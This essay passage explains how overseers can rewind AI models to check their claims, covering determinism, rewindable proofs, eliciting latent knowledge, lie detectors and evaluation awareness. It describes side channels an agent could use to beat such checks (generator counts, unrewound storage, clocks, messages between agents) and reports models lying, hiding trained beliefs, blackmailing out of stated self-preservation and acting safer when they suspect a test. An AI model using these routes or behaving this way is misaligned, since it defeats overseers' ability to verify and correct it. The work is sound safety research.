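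Because of rounding, recomputing a model's state can also give a different result from restoring it. Qin and colleagues had one copy of a model generate a response. They then gave another copy the prompt and the response so far, as an overseer would when rebuilding a model's state from a transcript, and compared the two copies' scores at each position. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B in the default mode of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, only 53 of 384 comparisons matched exactly.

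Deterministic modes helped, but not reliably. Qin and colleagues tested four deterministic configurations. On Llama, three of them matched in all 384 cases, and the other matched in only 3. On Gemma 3 4B, the best of the four matched in 192 of 384. Their own program, Vosti, matched in every case on both models, and they have a machine-checked proof, under stated assumptions, that it is deterministic. Their test counts any difference in any score, however small, as a mismatch, so a mismatch does not necessarily change the text.

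### The cost of exact repetition

One remedy is to use routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such routines, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's texts about Feynman were identical. But the routines made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

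Making one user's output deterministic can also slow down other users' requests. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), a server handled eleven requests at once. Only one needed deterministic output, but the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's throughput fell by 56 per cent, to about 415 tokens per second.

Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 per cent with these routines and built an alternative. Their system processes each prompt alone, then pads every later batch to a fixed size, such as 256 requests, so that the faster routines always add in the same order. It produced between 15 and 324 per cent more output than the batch-independent routines. The padding wastes computation when few requests are active. With a single request, their system was slower than the batch-independent routines once the padded size exceeded 64. But an overseer that puts hundreds of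 questions to copies of one model can fill most of each batch with real requests.

An overseer with a machine to itself can more simply use ordinary software and run one request at a time. The batch then never changes, but much of the hardware sits idle. In every case, the overseer should restore the snapshot on the same type and number of GPUs with the same software, because Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover changes to any of these.

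### When an honest model contradicts itself

Random sampling can make an honest prover fail. Take three points, A, B and C, each connected to the other two. There are six ways to colour them red, green and blue without a clash. Suppose an honest model hasn't chosen one of the six when the overseer takes the snapshot. A copy asked about A says red. Another copy, asked about B, makes a fresh choice and is equally likely to name any of the three colours, so the two answers clash a third of the time. The model survives 25 trials with probability

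$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^{25} \approx 0.00004.$$

The cheating prover with four points in an earlier section had about a 1 per cent chance of surviving 25 trials. An honest model that hasn't settled on its answers is far less likely to survive them than a cheating one that has.

Restoring the random seed doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. If both copies use the same random number to choose among the same three equally likely colours, both choose the same colour, so their answers are repeatable but always clash. The model has to commit to a colouring before the snapshot, for instance by writing it down, so that every copy reads from the same text.

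Once it has done so, only occasional errors remain. If each answer is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the overseer asks 100 questions, an honest model answers them all correctly with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. The overseer can reduce errors by asking five copies each question and taking the majority answer. At least three copies must then be wrong on the same question, which happens about once in 100,000 questions, so the model passes all 100 about 99.9 per cent of the time. The copies need different random numbers here, because with the same ones they would all make the same error.

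Differences in wording cause another kind of false alarm. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, but a verifier that compares answers word for word would reject them as inconsistent. Requiring short answers in a fixed format avoids this.

### Whether noise helps a dishonest model

Guan and colleagues' soundness guarantee assumes that a snapshot includes the prover's random choices. An overseer could instead restore everything else and have each copy draw new random numbers. Soundness still holds in that case if the new numbers are independent of the overseer's other questions and the overseer uses only one answer to each question.

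To see why, let $D_h$ be the distribution of the prover's reply after the message history $h$. Because the replies to different histories are independent, nothing changes if we imagine drawing a reply from $D_h$ for every possible $h$ before the questioning starts. These replies make up a function $f$, and soundness limits the verifier's error for every function:

$$\Pr[\text{accept}] = \mathbb{E}_f\bigl[\Pr[V^f(x) = 1]\bigr] \leq \max_f \Pr[V^f(x) = 1] \leq \varepsilon.$$

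For example, a prover that picks a random colour for each of the four points passes a trial with probability $2/3$, less than the $5/6$ it could achieve with a fixed colouring. Taking the majority of five answers doesn't help a cheating prover either, because the majority answer to one question still doesn't depend on any other question.

The argument fails if the random numbers carry information from one branch to another. Suppose the prover can read how many numbers its generator has produced, and restoring the prover doesn't reset this count. If the prover uses one number per answer, it can answer red when the count is even and green when it is odd. The two ends of an edge then always get different colours, and the prover passes every trial. An ordinary language model can't read its sampler's count, but an agent with access to the machine might be able to.

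Running several copies in one batch can also let them affect each other. The rounding in one copy can depend on how many others are in the batch. *DiFR* describes a more direct effect in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Which parts a token uses can depend on the other texts in the batch, so one copy's answer could depend on another copy's question. It seems difficult for a model to turn these small effects into a usable signal, but an overseer can rule them out by running the copies one at a time.

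### Storage that the overseer doesn't rewind

The generator's count defeats the colouring check with a single bit stored outside the snapshot. An AI agent may have access to far more storage that the overseer doesn't rewind, and if the agent can write to any of it, Guan and colleagues' guarantee could fail.

Many agents keep notes between sessions. The overseer can restore these notes along with everything else, or make them read-only while it asks questions. Read-only access is safe because a prover with fixed notes still answers as a function of the messages. The overseer can also restore files on the agent's own machine if the agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be saved and restored as a whole. A shared network drive lies outside the virtual machine, so an agent could save a file there on one branch and read it on the next.

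The overseer also has to control the agent's clock. The first question comes just after the snapshot and the next comes later, so an agent that knows the time can tell them apart and answer red to one and green to the other. The overseer can hide the clock or reset it with each restore.

The server's cache survives a restore by design because it saves work when two requests begin with the same text. If the server matched the wrong text, the cache would carry information between branches. Qin and colleagues' program finds possible matches by comparing short fingerprints, then checks that the tokens are identical, so different texts that share a fingerprint can't cause this error.

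If the agent sends a message to another agent, restoring only the sender leaves the recipient's memory intact, and the recipient can tell the sender about the earlier question. The overseer must restore both agents to the same moment, along with any messages in transit between them, or cut the connection. Keeping agents apart can be difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

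Rewinding an agent cannot undo its effects on the outside world. If the overseer rewinds an agent to a point before it sent an email, the agent has no record of the email and may send it again, so ten branches could produce ten emails. A reply to one of them could also reveal what happened on another branch.

The overseer doesn't have to remove every outside source, though. A read-only archive of the web is harmless because it gives the same answer to the same request, whatever the agent has asked before. It acts like the theorem's oracle, which both parties may consult. A live website where the agent can post a comment isn't safe, because its later answers can depend on what the agent posted.

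An overseer could pause an agent during a task, copy its state, and question the copy in a closed environment. The agent may have prepared for this, but soundness already allows the prover to choose any strategy in advance.

### How long a restore takes

Guan and colleagues' measurements leave out the cost of restoring the prover, which for a real model means copying its state before every query. The published configuration of Qwen3-235B-A22B gives an idea of the cost. The model has 94 layers. For each token, every layer stores four keys and four values, each consisting of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes

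$$2 \times 94 \times 4 \times 128 \times 2 = 192{,}512 \text{ bytes}.$$

A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore has a cache of about 19 gigabytes. The weights take up about 470 gigabytes at the same precision, but they don't change during the conversation, so the overseer doesn't have to copy them. If the cache is in the server's main memory and the connection to the GPUs carries 50 gigabytes per second, restoring it takes about 0.4 seconds.

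Recomputing the cache from the transcript takes longer than copying it. The model uses 22 billion of its weights for each token, at about two operations per weight, which comes to $4.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations for the whole transcript. Comparing each token with all the earlier ones takes about another $1.5 \times 10^{16}$. A server with eight GPUs that sustains $3 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second would take almost seven seconds to do both. For 1,000 questions, recomputing would take nearly two hours, compared with less than seven minutes for copying.

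The overseer can avoid most of the copying too. In Qin and colleagues' program, requests that begin with the same text share one copy of that text's cache, which the program never alters, and each request stores its new keys and values separately. A question and answer of 200 tokens add only about 39 megabytes, so a thousand branches would need about 58 gigabytes in total, instead of 19 terabytes for a thousand full copies. The main burden is then the time the model takes to answer.

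One saved cache also covers every earlier point in the conversation, because the overseer can return to token 50,000 by ignoring the entries after it. Some models replace part of the cache with a running summary that they overwrite at each token, so for those the overseer has to save the summary at every point it may want to return to. If an agent uses a virtual machine, the snapshot must also include the machine's memory and files, which could take longer to restore than the model's cache.

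### Quantum provers

If the prover were a quantum computer, the overseer couldn't take such a snapshot. Reading a reply can disturb the prover's state, and quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to copy an unknown state beforehand. Gunn, Ju and colleagues (2022) explain in *Commitments to Quantum States* that earlier methods of extraction from quantum provers relied heavily on recording their replies, which was possible because the information was classical. To extract quantum information, the researchers instead swap the prover's message for another one. The prover then loses part of the proof it committed to, so the researchers also had to develop a new way to rewind it. Today's AI models run on conventional computers, so an overseer can copy their weights, text, caches and random seeds exactly, as often as needed.

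## Whether rewinding can reveal what an AI knows

An overseer that can restore a model exactly can also run an extractor on it. The extractors in earlier sections recover secret exponents and solutions to puzzles. An overseer more often wants to know whether a model believes its own report, or what it is leaving out. Extraction can answer such questions only under three conditions:

- someone can check whether a proposed witness is genuine;
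- the prover's success in the protocol depends on having the witness;
- the extractor can question the prover repeatedly from the same state.

### A software bug and a safe plan

Suppose a model claims to have found an input that crashes a program. If it hands over the input, anyone can check it by running the program, so the overseer needs no extractor. But suppose the model has instructions to keep the input confidential, so it offers only to prove that it has one.

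The protocol then determines whether the prover needs the input to succeed. A fluent description of a bug might convince an engineer even if the bug doesn't exist. The construction by Guan and colleagues is stricter. In this case, the prover's encoded string would hold the input and a record of the program crashing. If the string is not close to a valid encoding, the prover passes with probability at most $1/12$.

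This also gives the overseer an extractor. A deterministic prover fixes its first string before it receives any message, so the string is the same in every run. If the prover passes more than one time in twelve, the string must be close to a valid encoding. The overseer can read the whole string by restoring the prover once for each position, then correct the errors and run the program on the recovered input. Guan and colleagues prove soundness rather than extraction, but their bound supports this argument if the code has an efficient method of error correction. The overseer needs four million questions to read a string of four million symbols, many more than the verifier asks.

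Suppose a model has planned an upgrade of a hospital's record system, and the overseer asks whether the plan is safe. If the plan is unsafe, there may be a witness that shows it, such as a sequence of steps that deletes the only backup, which an engineer can reproduce on a test system. Usually no witness can show that a plan is safe, because safety is a claim about everything that could go wrong.

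Suppose the model knows about the backup and says the plan is safe. An engineer could check this flaw, but the model's success in reassuring the overseer doesn't depend on knowing about it. A model that had never noticed the flaw would be just as reassuring. Let $f_1$ be the next-message function of the model that conceals the flaw and $f_0$ that of a model that is unaware of it. If

$$f_1(\rho_1, \ldots, \rho_j) = f_0(\rho_1, \ldots, \rho_j)$$

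for every sequence of messages, then every black-box extractor gets the same replies from both models and produces the same output. It can find the flaw by questioning the first model only if it could also find it by questioning the second.

Rewinding lets the overseer question the model repeatedly in both cases, but it supplies no other condition. Knowledge soundness gives no guarantee about a prover that hides what it knows. In practice a model may not hide its knowledge perfectly, so $f_1$ and $f_0$ may differ on some questions. Most experiments on lying test for such differences.

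### When nobody can check the answer

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a case where a model's performance depends on a hidden fact, but nobody can easily check the model's answers about that fact. An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. Its predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the security camera will show. People then choose a plan whose forecast looks good. Some plans would put a convincing fake in front of the camera. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must represent the fake in some form, although the video shows no sign of it.

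The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on simple scenarios where people know what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms, while a human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would deceive the person. If the people labeling the training examples make mistakes, the human simulator does better because it reproduces them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses this distinction to describe models whose outputs suit what an evaluator can observe.

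Harder training examples rule out some reporters that imitate people, but not all of them. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. One person tampers with it through weakness 9 and labels the example correctly, while an observer considers only weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer. A reporter that imitates someone who checks all 100 gets every such example right. That reporter still fails if the SmartVault uses a weakness that no person would understand.

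Asking more questions doesn't settle it either. Imagine two vaults with the same video. The first contains the diamond, and a person who watches the video would be right about everything in it. The second contains a fake that the person can't detect. An honest reporter for the first vault and a human simulator for the second give the same answer to every question. Any overseer that can question the reporter but can't inspect the vault therefore satisfies

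$$\Pr[\text{accept the false account}] = \Pr[\text{accept the honest account}].$$

An overseer that accepts the honest reporter 99 per cent of the time also accepts the human simulator 99 per cent of the time. Rewinding doesn't help, because the two reporters have the same next-message function. The human simulator doesn't have to invent consistent lies, since all its answers describe an intact vault. To distinguish the two cases, the overseer needs access to something that differs between them, such as the diamond itself, examined by a person, or the predictor's internal computation.

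An overseer could also compare answers about different plans. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the tampering is obvious in one video and invisible in the other. A human simulator reports tampering only in the first, which should make the overseer suspicious. Restoring the reporter between questions makes this test harder to pass, because the reporter must give consistent answers across all the plans without knowing which others the overseer will ask about.

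Christiano and colleagues answer that a reporter could learn to "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply". They suspect that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would establish the truth. The strategy may also take little computation, because the amount depends mostly on how people picture the world and need not grow as the predictor becomes more complex, whereas the computation for honest translation may. They say this argument is far from conclusive and that some consistency check might still make honesty the easier strategy.

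"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives no formal definition of knowledge, but it lists informal signs of it. One is that some feature of the model's computation tracks a fact and the model performs better as a result. By this standard, the predictor knows about the fake regardless of what the reporter says. Under the cryptographic definition, the predictor knows only what an efficient procedure with access to it can compute. An extractor that only asks questions may therefore miss a fact that the predictor regularly uses.

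### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, tested whether a model that has just lied answers other questions differently. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly when asked normally. When asked follow-up questions about its lies, GPT-3.5 stood by them more than 80 per cent of the time, and it never said yes to "Did you just lie?"

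Their detector uses 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some concern lying in general, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Others are factual, and some have no right answer, including one in an invented language. The detector asks one question after the suspected lie, records the answer, then returns the conversation to the point just after the lie and asks the next, so that no answer influences another. A simple statistical classifier then uses the 48 answers to estimate the probability that the model lied.

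Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the classifier on lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The classifier's AUC was above 0.99 for questions on new topics. It was 0.76 in 52 role-playing scenarios where a lie would help the model achieve a goal, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. When the model agreed with a wrong answer the user had suggested, the AUC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Using the probabilities the model assigned to yes and no, instead of its answers alone, raised this to 0.74.

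The detector seems to respond to a model's general tendency to lie. Its scores correlated strongly with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It raised a false alarm when a model had been told to lie but hadn't yet lied. When the experimenters replaced an honest model's correct answer with a false one, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. These scores are useful, but they give only the probability that the salesman lied about the battery's life, whereas an extractor would return the actual battery life.

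### Lies that training has instilled

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested a version of this detector and three others on more recent models. They first told 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about facts the models knew. All four detectors worked better on more capable models.

They then trained 13 models to hide something. One assumes the user is a woman. It chooses feminine forms when it translates a sentence about the user into French, and it states the assumption in its written reasoning. But if the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it denies having any information about this.

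Three of the detectors did much worse on these models. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, and 0.5 is chance. A probe is a classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes internally while processing text.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, lies on instruction | AUC, trained lies |
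|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The AUC for unrelated questions stayed above 0.5, so some signal remained, but the detector's fixed threshold no longer separated lies from honest answers. Training doesn't explain the whole drop, because unrelated questions also did poorly when the experimenters merely instructed ordinary models to hide the user's gender. Training does seem to have caused the drop for the "did you lie?" probe, which had worked well on the instructed models.

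The remaining detector, another AI model that reads the subject's written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained models. But the experimenters had trained those models on examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so the comparison favours a detector that reads reasoning. Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity behind this, which is that testing a lie detector requires models that believe the opposite of what they say. Showing that a model holds such a belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can't include lies that leave no trace in any setting.

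The model may also have no belief for rewinding to reveal. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may now believe it is green, or may have learned only to produce the sentence.

The evidence leaves it plausible that lie detectors can help auditors alongside other methods. Cooney and colleagues distinguish this from the more ambitious hope that detectors could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95 per cent chance that it does not believe it has a particular goal. They consider this far out of reach with current methods.

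The effect of a follow-up question also depends on the model and the material. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a test that added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a scripted yes before applying a probe. This made little difference overall when the probe's training data resembled the task. On separate datasets, it greatly improved detection for Llama models in one case, did not help them in another, and made detection worse for Qwen models.

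### Contradictions as evidence

Another approach is to look for answers that can't all be true. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model cross-examine another. For example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. Under questioning, it names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and Hera as the wife of Zeus, so the examiner rejects the original claim. Across several models and sets of factual questions, the examiner detected more than 70 per cent of false claims, and more than 80 per cent of the claims it rejected were false.

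The examiner asks its questions in a single conversation of at most five turns, and the other model can see its own earlier answers. That works for honest mistakes, because the model isn't trying to hide them. A model lying deliberately could use its earlier answers to keep its story consistent. Rewinding the model to the same point before each question would remove this advantage, but Cohen and colleagues didn't test that.

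*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compares a model's answers to separate but related inputs, which can expose errors even when nobody knows the right answer. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would sometimes get worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the experimenters added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

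A contradiction between answers shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Consistent answers show much less, since a chess engine that gave every position the same score would pass any test that compares equivalent positions. The two replies in Schnorr's protocol are more informative because the verifier's equation ties both of them to one secret number.

### Rewinding a model's reasoning

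Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers can rewind such a model to a point partway through its reasoning and let it continue many times to see how each sentence affects the outcome.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used rewinding in a scenario where an AI agent can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. Some of the agents wrote that their own survival took precedence over ethical considerations, which suggests that self-preservation motivated the blackmail. To test this, the researchers collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models. For every sentence in these chains, they restored the text before it and generated 100 continuations.

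Removing a sentence once isn't enough, because the model may express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore looked at continuations in which the idea never returned. They measured a sentence's importance as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{idea absent})\;\|\;p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{sentence present})\,\bigr],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions and is zero if they are the same. For sentences about self-preservation it was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, a change from 50 per cent to between 52 and 54 per cent gives a value of about this size. The idea was also easy to remove, usually disappearing after one to four attempts. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more.

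The experiment showed how little effect the stated motive had, which an ordinary transcript couldn't have shown. But it doesn't reveal the real motive, because something the model never wrote down may have influenced every continuation.

In a further experiment on influences of this kind, the researchers gave a smaller model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each, they picked a chain of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, had the model continue from there 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

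The model gave the wrong answer more often as the researchers copied more sentences, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced the reasoning throughout. The model also wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is reconsidering, 30 per cent less often when it had the hint. The researchers could attribute these effects to the hint because they had supplied it, but an overseer that noticed a similar bias would have to work out where it came from.

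Wording affects these experiments too. Inserting sentences that the researchers had written to discourage blackmail changed the outcome very little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated blackmail entirely. An overseer that inserts its own text may therefore learn mainly how the model responds to text the model would not have written.

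*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses resampling to measure how one sentence in a model's reasoning affects later sentences and the final answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses a quicker test, which stops the reasoning after a given step and adds the words "The final result is" to make the model answer immediately. The experimenters repeat this with slightly altered numbers in the step. If the answer hardly depends on the step, they call the step decorative. Both methods measure how the written reasoning affects the answer, and the answer may differ from what the model believes.

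### Auditors that roll a conversation back

At least one auditing tool, Petri, also has rewinding as a standard feature. Anthropic launched this set of open-source alignment tests in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One AI model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the results of any tools the target model tries to use. Another model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception.

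The auditor can return the target to an earlier point in the conversation. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the auditor remembers the abandoned branch, while the target doesn't. An extractor has the same advantage over a prover. Unlike an extractor, the auditor has no rule for computing a secret from the branches. It uses what it saw on one branch to decide what to try on the next.

This is a good way to find rare behaviour. If the target does something harmful on 1 per cent of branches, 100 independent branches will show it at least once with probability

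$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

A harmful branch shows that the target can behave harmfully, but it is weak evidence of how often the target does so in ordinary use, because the auditor was looking for conversations that would produce the behaviour.

### How much many branches can show

An overseer can find out what an AI model would have said if the question had been different, or if something else had been asked first, by changing that one detail and keeping the rest of the model's state the same. Nobody can do this with a human witness, who can hear a question for the first time only once.

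Suppose it asks 200 copies of the hospital's model about the plan and tells half of them that an independent engineer will review it. If 95 of those 100 mention the risk to the backup and only 40 of the others do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model can identify the risk, but it is more likely to mention it when told about a review.

The overseer may not need the comparison. If one copy describes how the plan deletes the backup, an engineer can test that claim, just as anyone can test an input that crashes a program. To hide the flaw, a model has to hide it on every branch. If it reveals the flaw 1 per cent of the time, at least one of 500 independent branches will reveal it with probability 99.3 per cent. This doesn't prove that the original model knew about the flaw, because the copy may have discovered it only when the overseer asked, but that makes no difference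 to whether the plan should be used. The overseer also has to check false alarms, since a model asked 500 times for flaws will probably invent some.

The argument is much weaker if the model is good at hiding things. A model that refuses on every branch to discuss the backup reveals nothing about it, although the overseer can reject a plan that the model won't explain. A model with a fixed false account can repeat it every time the overseer asks the question. The results of Cooney and colleagues show that training can make hidden beliefs hard to detect, even though nobody had trained their models to evade the detectors. Disagreement between copies doesn't prove concealment, since random sampling also produces it. As with obfuscated arguments, a model may consistently support a false claim without knowing where the error is.

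Running many branches is therefore better for exposing a flaw than for showing that there is none. One answer that reveals a flaw is enough if someone can check it, but 500 reassuring answers may all be based on the same false account.

### When the model recognises the test

The soundness bound of a rewindable proof holds even if the model notices that someone is testing it and changes its behaviour. Guan and colleagues' definition covers every function from messages to replies, including functions that give different replies when the messages show signs of a test. Once the overseer has extracted an input that crashes a program, that input crashes it whether or not the model recognised the test.

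To predict what the model will do later, however, the overseer needs an assumption that connects tests to ordinary use. Tests give the value of $f$ only on the message histories that occur in them, and without such an assumption, $f$ could take any value on the histories that occur in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, points out that safety benchmarks usually make such an assumption without stating it.

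Running more branches doesn't remove the problem. If 1,000 independent branches from one snapshot contain no harmful action, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate from that snapshot is below 0.3 per cent. But if something in the snapshot reveals the test, all 1,000 branches share that clue, and they may provide no evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Snapshots from real use are better because the earlier conversation contains no artificial clues, although the overseer's question may still reveal the test.

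*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test as mixed. It cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that models behaved more safely when they said they were being tested, and that this awareness caused one model, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more requests. It also cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about a test made models less likely to take covert actions. Some of the apparent improvement from training models not to scheme may therefore come from the models recognising the test.

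An overseer can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. In another experiment that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites, researchers trained models on documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks without saying that they recognised a test.
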